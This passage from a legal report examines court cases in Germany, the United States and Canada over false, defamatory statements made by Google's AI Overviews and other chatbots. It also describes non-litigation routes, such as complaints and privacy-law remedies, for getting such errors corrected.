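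The judgment leaves unclear when Google's duty to check a statement begins. The court suggested that it might begin only when someone complains. This suggestion fits poorly with the rest of the reasoning, since people who make a statement themselves are normally responsible for it from the start. The judges did not have to resolve this because the publishers had complained by email and through the form, and Google had still not compared the text with its sources. They did decide that the duty is not limited to obvious violations.

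*AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026), by the German law firm Grünecker, says this part of the ruling may matter more to search companies than the question of whose statement it was. If other courts agree, Google could no longer answer a complaint by saying that the error was not apparent at first glance, and someone would have to read the sources.

### Google's defences

At the hearing, Google argued that sensible users know not to blindly trust AI-generated information and can check it by opening the links. The court replied that a statement is still false even if readers could have disproved it with more research. It compared the Overview to the front page of a newspaper. German courts have long accepted that some people read only the headlines, so a publisher can be liable for a headline that makes sense by itself, whatever the article inside adds.

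The Overview also made sense by itself, and the judges found no hint in it that it might be unreliable. They added that if everyone had to check all the links, the feature would lose much of the usefulness Google claimed for it. That is a good answer to the general argument that users can check the links, but the finding that there was no hint depends on what was on the screen, and a prominent warning might change it in another case.

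As evidence, Google had posts on review sites and forums in which people complained about the publishers' unfriendly service, unjustified reminders and subscriptions they had paid for but not received. But because the factual claims were damaging, Google had to prove them, and the court did not accept reviews by unknown users as proof. The reviews also did not describe customers being tricked into subscriptions.

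The court classified the statement that the publishers were known for dubious practices as an opinion, and German constitutional law protects even harsh or unreasonable opinions. Google still lost on this statement because the opinion rested mainly on the false connection with the other companies. The judges also gave Google's freedom of expression less weight than usual because the opinion came from an algorithm and did not express anyone's convictions.

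The court refused to ban two of the statements the publishers challenged. The first was that they worked with a particular debt collector. The court did not consider this damaging enough to make Google prove it, and the publishers had not shown that it was false. The second was that they sold subscriptions and collected debts in a dubious way. The court said neither summary contained this statement, which is puzzling because the 20 January text, as reproduced in the judgment, ends by warning of a known scheme of exactly this kind.

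### Why European intermediary rules did not protect Google

Under Article 6 of the European Union's Digital Services Act, adopted in 2022, a hosting service, which stores content for its users, is not liable for illegal content as long as it does not know about it and acts promptly once it does. LG München I held that Google could not rely on this rule because the false statement was Google's own content, so Google had not acted merely as a host.

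The rule would probably not have prevented the injunction even if Google had been a host. Article 6 allows national courts to order a hosting service to end or prevent a violation, and the Munich judges read this as covering claims like the publishers'. The decision that the content was Google's own would therefore matter more in a later lawsuit for damages, where the rule could otherwise defeat the claim.

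Two other European laws had little effect on the case. The court read the EU's AI Act as only allowing the publishers to complain to a regulator, not as replacing their rights under German law. The General Data Protection Regulation, which gives people rights over information about themselves, did not apply because the plaintiffs were companies.

### The order and Google's appeal

The court granted an interim injunction that forbids Google to repeat certain claims about the publishers as they appeared in the two summaries. For each breach, the court can fine Google up to €250,000. It can also order members of the company's management to serve up to six months' detention, with a limit of two years in total. The fines go to the state, not the victim. The publishers had not asked for damages. Google has to pay 80% of both the court costs and the publishers' legal fees.

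The court rejected Google's argument that an order was unnecessary because machine learning had since revised the text. Google had not signed an undertaking with a penalty attached, and its algorithms might produce the same accusations again. The judges also refused to limit the order to Germany, since other EU countries recognise such judgments.

A Google spokesperson told Reuters that the case concerned "specific and narrow errors", not the basic way AI Overviews displays web content, and that the company planned to appeal (So, 2026, *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling*). No one appears to have reported since whether it did. A losing party in Germany has one month to appeal after receiving the full written judgment, so the deadline has almost certainly passed. Any appeal would end at the Higher Regional Court in Munich, because the Federal Court of Justice does not hear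 appeals about interim injunctions. The Federal Court of Justice could consider the dispute only if the parties went on to a full lawsuit.

### The Berlin ruling on imitation perfumes

Four days after the Munich judgment, another German court described AI Overviews very differently. The case, LG Berlin II (2026) (52 O 62/26 eV), concerned "scent twins", which are cheap perfumes made to smell like famous ones. The applicant belonged to a perfume and cosmetics group. When users asked Google for scent twins of one of its brands, AI Overviews and AI Mode listed sellers and linked to their websites. Google also placed advertisements for the originals and the imitations above some of the Overviews.

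The perfume company asked for an injunction under trademark and unfair competition law. It argued, much as the publishers had, that Google created new content of its own by combining material from other websites. The Berlin Regional Court II rejected the application on 1 June 2026 and ordered the company to pay the costs.

Under EU trademark law, the owner of a brand can stop another business from using the name only if that business uses it in its own commercial communication and has some control over the use. In 2010 the EU's Court of Justice decided that Google does not use a trademark merely by letting advertisers choose it as a keyword. The Berlin judges applied the same idea to AI summaries. They wrote that a reasonably attentive user recognises that Google has only created a new format for search results and does not expect Google to write content of its own. They thought this held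 even if a summary did not expressly refer to its sources.

The judges also found that Google did not steer the content of the summaries, which depended on what other people had published and how well it matched the search. They even said that Google has no influence on the choice of sources, which is hard to reconcile with Google's own account that its ranking systems retrieve the pages for AI Overviews. Their narrower point, that the perfume company had not shown that Google favoured its advertisers' websites, was better supported.

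The unfair competition claim failed because Google and the perfume company were not competitors. Google runs a search engine and received no payment for naming sellers of imitations in the AI text.

### How far the two courts disagree

The decisions are compatible because they answered different legal questions. Google can mention a perfume's name in a sentence without using the name to sell anything, but a sentence that falsely accuses the manufacturer of fraud is just as defamatory when it isn't selling anything. The facts also differed. The perfume company objected to summaries that compared its products with imitations, and its case did not depend on the AI inventing anything. It also told the Berlin court that it was not suing over a failure to act after a complaint.

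Lawyers differ on how far the rulings conflict. *KI Flash* (2026), from the German law firm SKW Schwarz, calls them "not necessarily contradictory". In its reading, both courts asked whether the text still looked like a search result or had become an independent statement, which depends on how far the particular summary goes beyond its sources. Grünecker sees "markedly different views" and leans towards the Berlin ruling. It warns that treating every generated answer as the provider's own could lead companies to remove too much lawful content.

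Grünecker also cites a European code of practice on the transparency of AI-generated content as support for the Berlin ruling, because under the code providers are not assumed to have written everything their models produce. This support is weak, since the code is not binding and was not written to decide who is responsible for a defamatory sentence. The concern about lawful content is more serious, because a company that faces fines might also stop showing accurate warnings about real scams.

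The Munich and Berlin courts disagreed about what users think they are reading. In both cases it mattered whether Google had made other people's content its own, and both courts judged this from the point of view of a reasonable user. The Munich court thought that user would take the summary as a finished answer, while the Berlin court thought the user would see a digest of other people's pages. Neither court cited a survey or an experiment. The MacIsaac incident supports the Munich court's view, because a band council acted on the summary, but one incident cannot establish how most people read.

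This disagreement would matter most if an Overview accurately summarised a false web page. Under the Berlin approach, Google could argue that users know the accusation comes from somebody else. The Munich judges were inclined to reject that defence. They held Google responsible even for claims that may have come from customer reviews, because the Overview had reworded them. If an accusation appears on no web page, the Overview does not fit Berlin's description of a summary of third-party content, so a Berlin judge could follow Munich without contradicting the perfume ruling.

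Other German decisions also point towards liability. Vetrugno, in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, a post on an Oxford law faculty blog, lists rulings from Frankfurt, Hamburg and Hamm and calls the pattern "convergence". That word is too strong, because the post does not discuss the Berlin decision and, according to PPC Land, the Frankfurt court accepted liability for a false Overview only in principle and dismissed the case because the summary was not false. The Hamburg case is closer to the Munich one, since the court applied the law on personal reputation to something a chatbot had made up. The Hamm court, which ruled under unfair competition law on 12 May 2026, allowed an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court, which may therefore first address the responsibility of AI providers in that case.

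### What the Munich reasoning would have meant for MacIsaac

The Munich court's central reasoning fits MacIsaac's case well, because the accusation against him also seems not to have come from any website. An Ontario judge who doubted that Google merely helps readers find other people's words could have cited the Munich judgment, though it would not have been binding.

The point about comparing a summary with its sources would also have helped MacIsaac if Google had claimed it took reasonable care. His case was simpler than the publishers' because the court would not have had to separate facts from opinions or consider what dissatisfied customers had written.

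Some of the Munich court's observations might not apply to MacIsaac's case, because the false text about him seems to have been a biography and may not have opened with a "Yes" or given readers advice. This probably makes little difference, since the Munich judges relied mainly on the claims that did not appear in the sources.

The cases differ most in what the plaintiffs wanted. The publishers asked the court to prevent future harm, which German law allows without proof of fault, while MacIsaac wanted compensation for past harm. In Germany he would generally have had to prove intent or negligence to get damages, so Ontario's strict liability was better for him. The Munich judgment could have supported his argument that the statement was Google's, but it gave no guidance on how much Google should pay.

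The Munich judgment would not have settled when Google's liability began either. The publishers had complained, and the accusations were still there eight days later, whereas MacIsaac lost his concert before he could complain. The court left open whether Google must check its summaries before it receives a complaint, so Google could have cited the same judgment to argue that it need not.

Under German law, MacIsaac could have sought an order barring Google from repeating the accusation, even after it had disappeared. He does not seem to have asked for such an order in Ontario. The threat of a fine for breaching it would have given Google a reason to keep the accusation from coming back. As an individual, he could also have tried to use European data protection law, which the publishers could not use.

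A later German case was much more like MacIsaac's. *Google haftet für den KI-Modus* (Pfitzer, 2026) reports that a doctor who had recently left a university hospital learned on 28 August 2026 that AI Mode was attributing to him a criminal conviction, a suspension from work and several employment lawsuits that belonged to another former professor. He wrote to Google the same day, and it replied that it would take no action. A lawyer's letter in September did not help either, and searches with additional words produced similar texts. The Aachen Regional Court then granted an interim injunction against Google. The ruling supports the idea that a person in MacIsaac's position can get a court order, but Google had refused to correct the error about the doctor, whereas the accusation against MacIsaac was disappearing from its results within days.

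## American defamation suits over AI statements, up to July 2026

Plaintiffs in the United States began suing over false AI statements in 2023, more than two years before MacIsaac lost his concert. American law is less favorable to them than Ontario law would have been to him. By July 2026, none of the suits described here had ended in a judgment for the plaintiff.

### Why American plaintiffs have more to prove

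The main obstacle comes from *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964). The newspaper had printed an advertisement for the civil rights movement that made some errors about the police in Montgomery, Alabama, and a jury awarded a city commissioner $500,000. The US Supreme Court overturned the award. It held that a public official cannot win a defamation suit over his official conduct without proving "actual malice", meaning that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was true. The court soon extended the rule to public figures, such as celebrities and prominent campaigners.

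Actual malice does not require spite. Carelessness does not prove it if the defendant honestly believed the story, because recklessness means publishing despite serious doubts. The plaintiff needs clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than "more likely than not". If the defendant is a company, the plaintiff must show that the people responsible for the publication had this state of mind, which is hard when software wrote the sentence and no employee read it.

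In the United States, private people and ordinary businesses can win compensation without proving actual malice, but they generally have to prove at least negligence. Ontario doesn't require any plaintiff to prove fault, and in *Hill* the Supreme Court of Canada declined to adopt the *Sullivan* rule. An American court would probably have treated a musician as well known as MacIsaac as a public figure. He would then have had to prove that someone at Google knew the accusation was false or seriously doubted that it was true.

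### Section 230 and text written by AI

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which Congress passed in 1996, also protects American internet companies. Under this law, an online service does not count as the publisher of information that someone else provided. Courts have generally applied it even when the company knew the information was false. The New York lawyer told A.B., the businessman in the Quebec case, that American law protected Google, presumably referring to Section 230.

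Section 230's protection does not extend to a company's own content, and the statute treats anyone responsible even "in part" for creating or developing information as a provider of it. A company whose model composes a new sentence seems to fit that description. The law professors Volokh and Bambauer (2026) argue in *Can AI Libel You?* that Section 230 does not protect AI-generated content at all.

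Google's possible defense that an AI Overview draws on other people's pages is weak if the accusation appears on none of them. The theory that AI-generated text is the company's own has already survived an early challenge in *Bouck*, an online advertising case. The judge let claims proceed on the basis that a platform's generative AI tools can make it a "creator" of unlawful content, according to Katten's *Kattison Avenue Newsletter* (2026). The ruling does not bind other courts, and the judge had to assume that the plaintiffs' allegations were true.

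### Walters v. OpenAI

In 2023 the journalist Fred Riehl asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit involving the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun rights group. ChatGPT falsely said that Mark Walters, a radio host, had been accused of defrauding the foundation and embezzling its money. Walters was not a party to the lawsuit. Riehl sat on the foundation's board and Walters was one of its spokesmen, so Riehl had good reason to be suspicious. Within 90 minutes he confirmed that the accusation was false.

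Walters sued OpenAI in a Georgia court that June. OpenAI failed to get the case dismissed at the start, but on 19 May 2025, after the two sides had gathered evidence, Judge Tracie Cason ruled for the company without a trial. The law firm Haynes Boone calls this the first known thoroughly reasoned American decision on defamation by AI.

Cason held that the answer had no defamatory meaning, because a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken it as fact. OpenAI had repeatedly warned users about errors, Riehl knew from experience that ChatGPT could make things up, and the version he used had a cutoff date earlier than the lawsuit he was asking about. Separately, Cason relied on the fact that Riehl had not believed the accusation.

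It is unclear how much the warnings would have mattered without the rest of this evidence. *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, on Eric Goldman's blog, points out that if disclaimers alone were enough, suing over AI errors would be pointless. The people at Sipekne'katik were in a very different position from Riehl. They may never have seen Google's warning, and they had no obvious reason to think a biography of a musician was invented.

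Walters also failed to prove fault. He presented no evidence of what a reasonable publisher in OpenAI's position would have done differently. He argued that OpenAI was negligent to release ChatGPT knowing that it would make false statements, but Cason replied that this would amount to strict liability. Her reasoning is persuasive under American law, but it would not have helped Google in Ontario.

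Cason found that Walters was a public figure, at least on this subject, and that OpenAI had not acted with actual malice. The company's expert described its efforts to reduce errors as "industry-leading", and Walters offered nothing to rebut this. Eric Goldman's blog notes that judging OpenAI by its industry's standards is problematic because a company of its size largely sets them.

Finally, Walters could not recover damages. He admitted that he had suffered no actual harm, which defeated any presumption of damage, and he could not get punitive damages because he had never asked OpenAI for a correction or retraction. The three grounds were independent, so Walters would have lost even if OpenAI had published no warnings (Tedone, 2026, *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability*).

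In July 2023 Jeffery Battle, a technologist, sued Microsoft for $25 million because its Bing search engine had confused him with Jeffrey Battle, a convicted terrorist. That error is much closer to the one about MacIsaac, but the case has produced no comparable ruling. According to Haynes Boone, the judge sent the dispute to private arbitration and put the lawsuit on hold.

### Wolf River Electric v. Google

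Wolf River Electric is a Minnesota company with about 200 employees that sells and installs solar panels. In *LTL LED, LLC v. Google LLC* (2025), the company alleges that its staff discovered on or around 2 September 2024 that Google was telling people it was "currently facing a lawsuit from the Minnesota Attorney General". The AI Overview listed high-pressure selling, hidden fees and misleading claims about savings. The attorney general had never sued the company.

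The Overview cited four pages. Two were about the attorney general's 2022 lawsuit against other solar companies, and according to the complaint neither mentioned Wolf River. The others were a customer review and a newspaper article about homeowners who faced hidden fees. The system may well have combined pages about Wolf River with pages about the companies the state had sued, much as it seems to have combined the two MacIsaacs. If so, shared subject matter was enough to cause the confusion, since the defendants' names were nothing like Wolf River's.

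Google's autocomplete also suggested searches such as "Wolf River Electric lawsuit Minnesota settlement", which produced further versions of the story. One Overview listed the company among solar lenders that the state had sued over hidden fees, although Wolf River does not lend money. Another advised readers who felt misled to contact the attorney general. The company alleges that several customers complained to the attorney general because of what Google told them.

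Wolf River found that a notice below one of the summaries described generative AI as experimental and advised readers to consult a professional for legal advice. Readers could see the notice only after clicking "Show more".

PPC Land's *Minnesota solar company sues Google over false AI generated claims* reports that sales staff noticed cancelled contracts late in 2024. The complaint gives details of four losses from March 2025:

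| Date | Customer | Value |
|---|---|---|
| 3 March | Customer who mentioned lawsuits found on Google | $39,680 |
| 4 March | Prospective customer who had read about the supposed lawsuit online | $26,400 |
| 5 March | Customer who left although the chief executive said the claims were false | $150,000 |
| 11 March | Non-profit organisation, for a solar and a lighting project | $174,044 |

The four lost sales were worth about $390,000 at full price. The lost profit would be smaller, and Wolf River would still have to prove that each customer relied on an Overview. In a letter to Google, the company claimed losses of $24.7 million for 2024 alone, and in June 2025 it estimated its damages at $110 million to $210 million. The four lost sales cannot support the 2024 figure because they all happened in 2025.

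The reported rulings so far concern only which court should hear the case. Wolf River sued in a Minnesota state court, and Google moved the case to federal court on 9 June 2025. Federal courts can hear disputes between citizens of different states if more than $75,000 is at stake. Large companies often prefer federal courts, partly because they worry that state courts favour local plaintiffs and partly because federal judges have a reputation for dismissing more cases.

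Google had 30 days to move the case to federal court once it could tell that the case qualified. According to Mealey's *Google Says Removal Of AI Defamation Case Was Timely* (2025), Google argued that the complaint did not make the amount at stake or the citizenship of Wolf River's owners immediately clear. Judge Jeffrey Bryan disagreed on 9 January 2026 and sent the case back to state court. Google had received the letter claiming $24.7 million with the complaint on 14 March 2025, so it was nearly two months late. No one appears to have reported a later ruling, so the case is presumably still pending in state court.

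Wolf River has a considerably stronger case than some earlier plaintiffs, according to The Volokh Conspiracy, the lawyers' blog that published extracts from Bryan's order. *Google Missed Key Deadline in Suit Alleging Google's AI Libeled Business* (2026) cites Wolf River's evidence of lost business and the fact that it does not appear to be a public figure. If the court agrees that it is not a public figure, Wolf River can win compensation by proving negligence. It could argue that a reasonable company would check whether the pages it cites for an accusation mention the business it accuses, which is a more specific precaution than any Walters proposed.

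### Starbuck v. Google

Robby Starbuck is a filmmaker and conservative activist in Tennessee who, according to Claims Journal, has campaigned on social media against diversity programmes at companies such as Walmart and Harley-Davidson. In April 2025 he sued Meta over a chatbot's false claim that he had taken part in the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021, and they settled in August. He sued Google in the Delaware Superior Court on 22 October 2025, seeking at least $15 million according to press reports at the time.

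Starbuck alleges that he had been warning Google for almost two years. In December 2023 he posted publicly about false statements from Bard, Google's chatbot at the time, and tagged Pichai. A Google employee contacted him, but in February 2024 she wrote that she had been unable to help and had resigned. Google's legal department received letters from him on 31 July and 12 August 2025.

His suit concerns 22 outputs from Google's AI tools between 14 August and 17 October 2025, after both letters. Judge Meghan Adams (2026), in *Starbuck v. Google LLC*, listed them all. Grouped by their main accusation, they are:

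- nine about sexual assault or other sexual misconduct, some of it involving minors
- four about stalking, abuse or neglect, two of which mentioned an ex-wife who does not exist
- four about taking part in the Capitol attack
- four about a criminal record, including a guilty plea after shooting a man in the leg
- one about falsely claiming to have served in the military

Starbuck alleges that the tools invented all of this, including the sources they cited, and Google did not argue in its motion that any of it was true. Google said publicly that most of his allegations related to Bard errors it had dealt with in 2023, and that a creative enough user can prompt a chatbot into saying something misleading (ABA Journal's *Google's AI platforms spread 'radioactive lies' about conservative activist, suit says*). The 2023 errors do not account for outputs from 2025. The argument about prompting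 could matter a great deal at trial if Starbuck used leading questions, but it would be a poor answer to someone like MacIsaac, because people looking him up were using an ordinary search engine.

Google asked Adams to dismiss the case, and on 24 July 2026 she refused. At this stage, a Delaware judge assumes the plaintiff's allegations are true and asks only whether he could conceivably win. This standard is easier to meet than the one federal courts use, and that explains most of the outcome.

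On publication, Google argued that Starbuck had not identified who received the outputs or in what circumstances. Adams thought Starbuck's allegations were detailed enough. Starbuck had mentioned his children and colleagues, a woman who asked him whether the assault allegations were true, and another person who believed he had been at the Capitol. He did not have to name them yet, though his lawyer acknowledged that the missing names might become a problem later.

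Starbuck also alleged that false statements about him had reached 2,843,917 users, a figure that came from Google's own AI. Google pointed out that he was asking the court to trust a system he accused of constantly making things up. Adams replied that it was possible the AI tracked its users and had reported the number correctly, and that she could not assume otherwise in Google's favour. The figure is very weak evidence, because a language model does not normally have access to records of other people's conversations, and exact numbers are the kind of detail such models invent.

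Google also cited *Walters*, arguing that its warnings would stop a reasonable reader from believing the outputs. Adams distinguished that case because the Georgia judge had ruled after seeing evidence of which warnings the reader received, while Adams had no comparable evidence. She added that Delaware law does not require the reader to have believed the statement.

Starbuck has to prove actual malice because both sides treated him as a public figure for the motion. Google again relied on its warnings. It also objected that he had not described what his letters contained, and that he had sent them to its lawyers rather than to the people who control the AI. Adams answered that the letters might have identified the same false statements and reached the responsible employees, who might then have done nothing. If Starbuck can prove this, he would have real evidence that people at Google knew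 the statements were false. She also considered an output, no more trustworthy than the user figure, in which the AI described itself as deliberately biased against people like him. She called the theory of deliberate bias "sensational" but would not disregard it before the parties had exchanged evidence.

Google argued that Tennessee law applied and that Starbuck had not alleged the damages it requires. Tennessee law does not presume that a defamatory statement caused damage, whereas Delaware law does for some kinds of accusation. Adams did not have to choose between the two states' laws, because Tennessee accepts emotional distress as harm. Starbuck had said he feared that someone would attack him or his family, and that death threats and the assassination of Charlie Kirk, another conservative commentator, had made the fear worse.

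The decision did not settle whether AI output can be defamatory. Google assumed that it can, for the purposes of the motion only, and Adams took no position. Google also did not raise Section 230. It may argue both points later, and Starbuck still has to prove his allegations.

### A later ruling on AI Overviews

In September 2026 Thomas Durkin, a federal judge in Illinois, let part of another suit against Google proceed, this one over AI Overviews. The plaintiff, James Keene, is a former FBI operative whose story became the television series *Black Bird*. According to Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026), he alleges that in May 2025 Google described him as serving a life sentence for murdering three women and wrongly cited Wikipedia as a source for the sentence. The life sentence appears to be that of Larry Hall, the suspected serial killer on whom Keene informed.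 If so, Google confused two people who have completely different names but appear in the same stories.

Google argued in January that ordinary users would not believe AI Overviews convey facts, because disclaimers accompany them (Mealey's, *Google* (2026)). This argument is hard to reconcile with its public assurance that it shows Overviews where it has high confidence in their quality. Durkin did not dismiss the case on this ground because the parties disagreed about whether a disclaimer had appeared.

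Keene must prove actual malice and relies on the complaints he sent Google starting on 27 May 2025. He alleges that Google privately apologised and blamed an unknown error. On 14 October 2026, he filed an amended complaint that added false statements from as recently as late September. Google had not responded to the amended complaint by the next day.

### How MacIsaac's case compares

| Case | Did a known reader believe it? | Measurable loss | Warning before the statements at issue |
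|---|---|---|---|
| *Walters* | No | None, as he admitted | None |
| *Wolf River* | Yes, several customers, according to the company | About $390,000 in identified sales, with far more claimed | None described in the complaint |
| *Starbuck* | Yes, one unnamed person, according to him | None specified, but he alleges emotional distress | Yes, repeatedly from December 2023 |
| MacIsaac | Yes, the First Nation's leaders | One cancelled concert, fee unknown | None reported |

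MacIsaac had the best evidence that somebody believed the statement, because the First Nation had already explained in writing that it acted on the false information. Wolf River and Starbuck will have to find people who read the statements about them and persuade them to testify. Google could not have repeated OpenAI's argument that the only known reader recognized the error.

MacIsaac had better evidence of loss than Starbuck, but not as good as Wolf River's. The cancelled concert was a real consequence, but he may have lost little money from it. A small financial loss would have mattered more in a state such as Tennessee than in Ontario.

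MacIsaac's biggest problem in an American court would have been that he had not warned Google beforehand. Starbuck can point to two letters that Google received before all 22 outputs, but MacIsaac had no chance to send one in time. His best argument for malice would have been that Google knowingly ran an error-prone system, and Walters lost on a similar argument. As a public figure, MacIsaac would probably have lost too, even though a reader believed the accusation and acted on it.

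The SPEECH Act, which Congress passed in 2010, could have kept American courts from enforcing an Ontario judgment in MacIsaac's favour. It bars them from enforcing a foreign defamation judgment unless the foreign law protected speech at least as well as American law does, or the plaintiff would have won under American law. MacIsaac would have had trouble meeting either condition, so he would probably have had to collect from Google's assets in Canada.

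## July 2026 onward: the suit ends without a ruling

MacIsaac filed his notice of discontinuance on 29 July 2026, five days after the Delaware judge allowed Starbuck's case against Google to continue. The news came out almost three weeks later, when CBC published *Musician Ashley MacIsaac ends lawsuit over Google AI summary* (2026) on 18 August. The Canadian Press reported the story the next day. Neither MacIsaac nor Google answered Ridder's requests for comment, and neither appears to have explained the decision since.

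### What a discontinuance does

Under Rule 23 of Ontario's Rules of Civil Procedure, a plaintiff can drop a suit without anyone's permission until pleadings close. Pleadings, the documents in which each side sets out its position, normally close once the defendant has filed a defence and the plaintiff has replied or run out of time to reply. After that, the plaintiff needs the court's permission or the consent of all the parties. Google had apparently not filed a defence, so MacIsaac could end the suit by filing a short form that does not require a reason.

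MacIsaac filed his statement of claim in February and had six months, until August, to deliver it to Google. The reports do not say whether he formally did so. If he had not, he would soon have had to deliver it or ask for more time, which may have prompted him to decide in late July whether to go on.

Within 30 days of a discontinuance, either side can ask the court to decide who pays the legal costs. That gave Google until 28 August, and no report mentions a request. Google probably had few costs to recover if it never filed a defence, and it would have looked bad asking MacIsaac for money after falsely calling him a sex offender.

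A discontinuance does not prevent the plaintiff from suing again over the same events, unless a court order or an agreement bars it. If he owes costs from the first suit, a judge can pause the second until he pays.

The first suit did not pause the time limit for filing a second one. Under Ontario's ordinary two-year limit, MacIsaac has until about mid-December 2027 to sue again, two years after he learned of the summary. He filed the first suit within the three months that the Libel and Slander Act allows for suits over newspapers and broadcasts, but a new suit would be too late if a judge decided that the Act also covers AI Overviews.

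He could also sue for a smaller amount in Ontario's Small Claims Court, which hears claims of up to $50,000. A plaintiff who loses there generally pays no more than 15% of the amount claimed towards the other side's legal fees.

### Why he may have stopped

MacIsaac and Google may have settled. Companies often pay to end a lawsuit on condition that the plaintiff keeps quiet about it, and MacIsaac, who had spoken to reporters in December and May, did not reply in August. But his silence is weak evidence of a deal, because he had already said in the May interview published by Narcity that he did not intend to talk to other news outlets about the case.

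The suit ended by discontinuance, which is slight evidence against a settlement. A defendant who pays to settle usually wants to be sure the plaintiff can't sue again, and a court order dismissing the case by consent protects against that more securely than a discontinuance. But Google could have got the same protection from a private agreement. No one has reported a settlement.

Cost is the only one of these explanations that MacIsaac had raised himself. He said in December 2025 that he could not afford a suit that might take years. According to Ridder, he filed for bankruptcy in 2000 with assets of $119,000 and debts of $305,633, offered his future earnings for sale on eBay during the 2008 financial crisis, and said in 2020, when the pandemic had stopped touring, that he was close to bankruptcy. This history suggests why he might have been wary of a long lawsuit against Google, though it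 doesn't show what he could afford in 2026.

A lawyer working for free would not have removed the financial risk, because Ontario courts usually order the loser to pay part of the winner's legal fees. The risk was greater if Google filed an anti-SLAPP motion, because a plaintiff who loses one normally has to pay all of the defendant's legal fees for the whole case, including the motion.

His lawyer may also have advised him to stop. The arguments for negligence and punitive damages were weak, and if he won only on defamation, the award might not have justified years of litigation. Rulings elsewhere are less likely to have discouraged him, since the Munich and Delaware decisions had both gone against Google.

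MacIsaac may instead have decided to wait. The Supreme Court of Canada may agree to hear A.B.'s case against Google, and he still has time to sue again. But nothing he or his lawyer has said publicly suggests that this was the plan.

Or he may have wanted to move on. The First Nation had apologised, and by May Google's summaries were warning readers about the mix-up. News stories about the lawsuit also kept putting his name beside the words "sex offender", as CBC's headline about the end of the suit did. The public record does not show which of these explanations is right, and several could be true.

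### Getting a false Overview corrected without suing

Someone who finds a false Overview about themselves should save it first, because the text may be different the next day. The record should include the whole summary, the pages linked beside it, the exact search and the date. They may also want to try a few similar searches, such as ones that add their town or occupation, because Google may correct one summary and still show the error in another.

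The quickest way to complain is to use the feedback buttons under the Overview. This takes a few seconds, but the person may never get a reply and cannot tell whether anyone read the complaint.

Google's legal removal form is slower but better suited to a serious accusation. The person complaining selects the Google product, identifies the problem as defamation, quotes the false words and explains why they are false. An Overview has no web address of its own, so the complaint should also include the search that produced it. Someone falsely accused of a crime can ask the police for a criminal record check and submit it as proof, much as A.B. did with his certificate from the Royal Canadian Mounted Police.

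Google may be slow to act, as the German publishers found, or refuse, as it did with the doctor in the Aachen case. A complaint is useful even then, because it shows when the company learned of the error. That date could matter a great deal if a Canadian court decided that liability begins only after notice. Anyone in Ontario who might sue later should also send Google a formal written notice within six weeks of finding the summary, in case a judge applies the Libel and Slander Act.

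Asking websites to correct their pages helps only if those pages are wrong, and the articles about the other MacIsaac were apparently accurate. A website can add a tag that keeps its text out of Google's snippets and Overviews, but a newspaper has little reason to make its story less visible to help a stranger.

These steps also do nothing to correct the accusation for people who have already read it. If the victim knows who those people are, writing to them directly and enclosing the record check may help more.

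### Complaining under federal privacy law

A person can also complain under the Personal Information Protection and Electronic Documents Act (PIPEDA), the federal statute that governs how businesses handle personal information in most of Canada, including Ontario and Nova Scotia. It requires personal information to be "as accurate, complete, and up-to-date as is necessary" for the purpose it serves. This is partly to reduce the chance that someone will use wrong information to make a decision about a person, as the First Nation did when it cancelled MacIsaac's concert.

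The first step is to write to the company's privacy office, identify the error and provide proof. If a person shows that information about them is wrong, PIPEDA requires the company to correct it. If the company refuses, the person can complain free of charge to the Privacy Commissioner of Canada, who investigates and reports on whether the company broke the law. The Commissioner cannot order the company to do anything, but after the report the person can go to the Federal Court, which can order the company to change its practices and award damages, including for humiliation.

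The Federal Court has awarded damages for an identity mix-up under this rule. In *Nammo v. TransUnion* (2010), a credit bureau gave a bank another person's bad credit information as if it were Mirza Nammo's, and the bank refused him a loan. The court ordered the bureau to pay him $5,000. The case suggests that PIPEDA could cover a mistake like Google's, but that the compensation would be small compared with what MacIsaac sought.

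Canadian regulators have since applied the accuracy rule to AI-generated text. On 6 May 2026, the federal Privacy Commissioner and his counterparts in Quebec, British Columbia and Alberta published the results of an investigation into ChatGPT. One question was whether OpenAI had taken reasonable steps to ensure that the information ChatGPT generates about people is accurate, according to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Joint Investigation of OpenAI OpCo, LLC* (2026). A summary by the law firm MLT Aikins, *Canadian privacy regulators release landmark joint investigation findings on OpenAI's ChatGPT*, lists accuracy and access rights among the areas where the regulators found deficiencies.

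OpenAI had argued that privacy law does not apply to text people generate for personal use. The regulators disagreed because the personal-use exemption protects individuals, not a company running a commercial service. Google would face the same difficulty if it argued that an Overview only answers somebody's private search.

The findings are not a court ruling, and they concern GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which OpenAI has since retired from ChatGPT. The findings also leave room for Google to defend itself. The rule requires only that information be accurate enough for its purpose, and the regulators acknowledged that limits on ChatGPT could restrict freedom of expression. Google might argue that an Overview is a starting point for research and comes with a warning. But ChatGPT also carried a notice that it could make mistakes, and the regulators still found a problem with accuracy.

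The federal Commissioner closed his part of the ChatGPT case without going to court. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada announced that OpenAI's existing and promised measures would address his concerns under PIPEDA. According to Engadget's *Canadian officials claim OpenAI violated federal and provincial privacy laws*, OpenAI promised to explain better, within six months, how people can challenge the accuracy of what ChatGPT tells users. The promise is modest, but a clear way to challenge a false statement would help people who cannot afford a lawyer.

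A privacy complaint can take years, which is its main weakness. The regulators opened the joint investigation in May 2023 and finished it three years later. MacIsaac's concert was days away, so even a fast investigation would have come too late to save it. A complaint is more useful against an error that keeps coming back.

### The Privacy Commissioner takes Google to court

An older complaint against Google shows how long enforcement can take. It began in June 2017, when a person objected to old news articles that appeared in searches for their name. According to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Investigation and recommendations concerning Google search engine service's compliance* (2025), police had arrested the person for allegedly not telling a sexual partner about their HIV status. Prosecutors stayed, or halted, the charge. The person blamed the articles for social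 stigma, lost job opportunities and a physical assault.

Google first argued that PIPEDA did not apply to its search engine. The Federal Court ruled against Google in 2021, and an appeal court upheld that decision in 2023. According to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada, the court found that "every component" of the search engine's business model was a commercial activity under the statute. It also rejected Google's argument that the search engine was exempt because it served only journalistic purposes.

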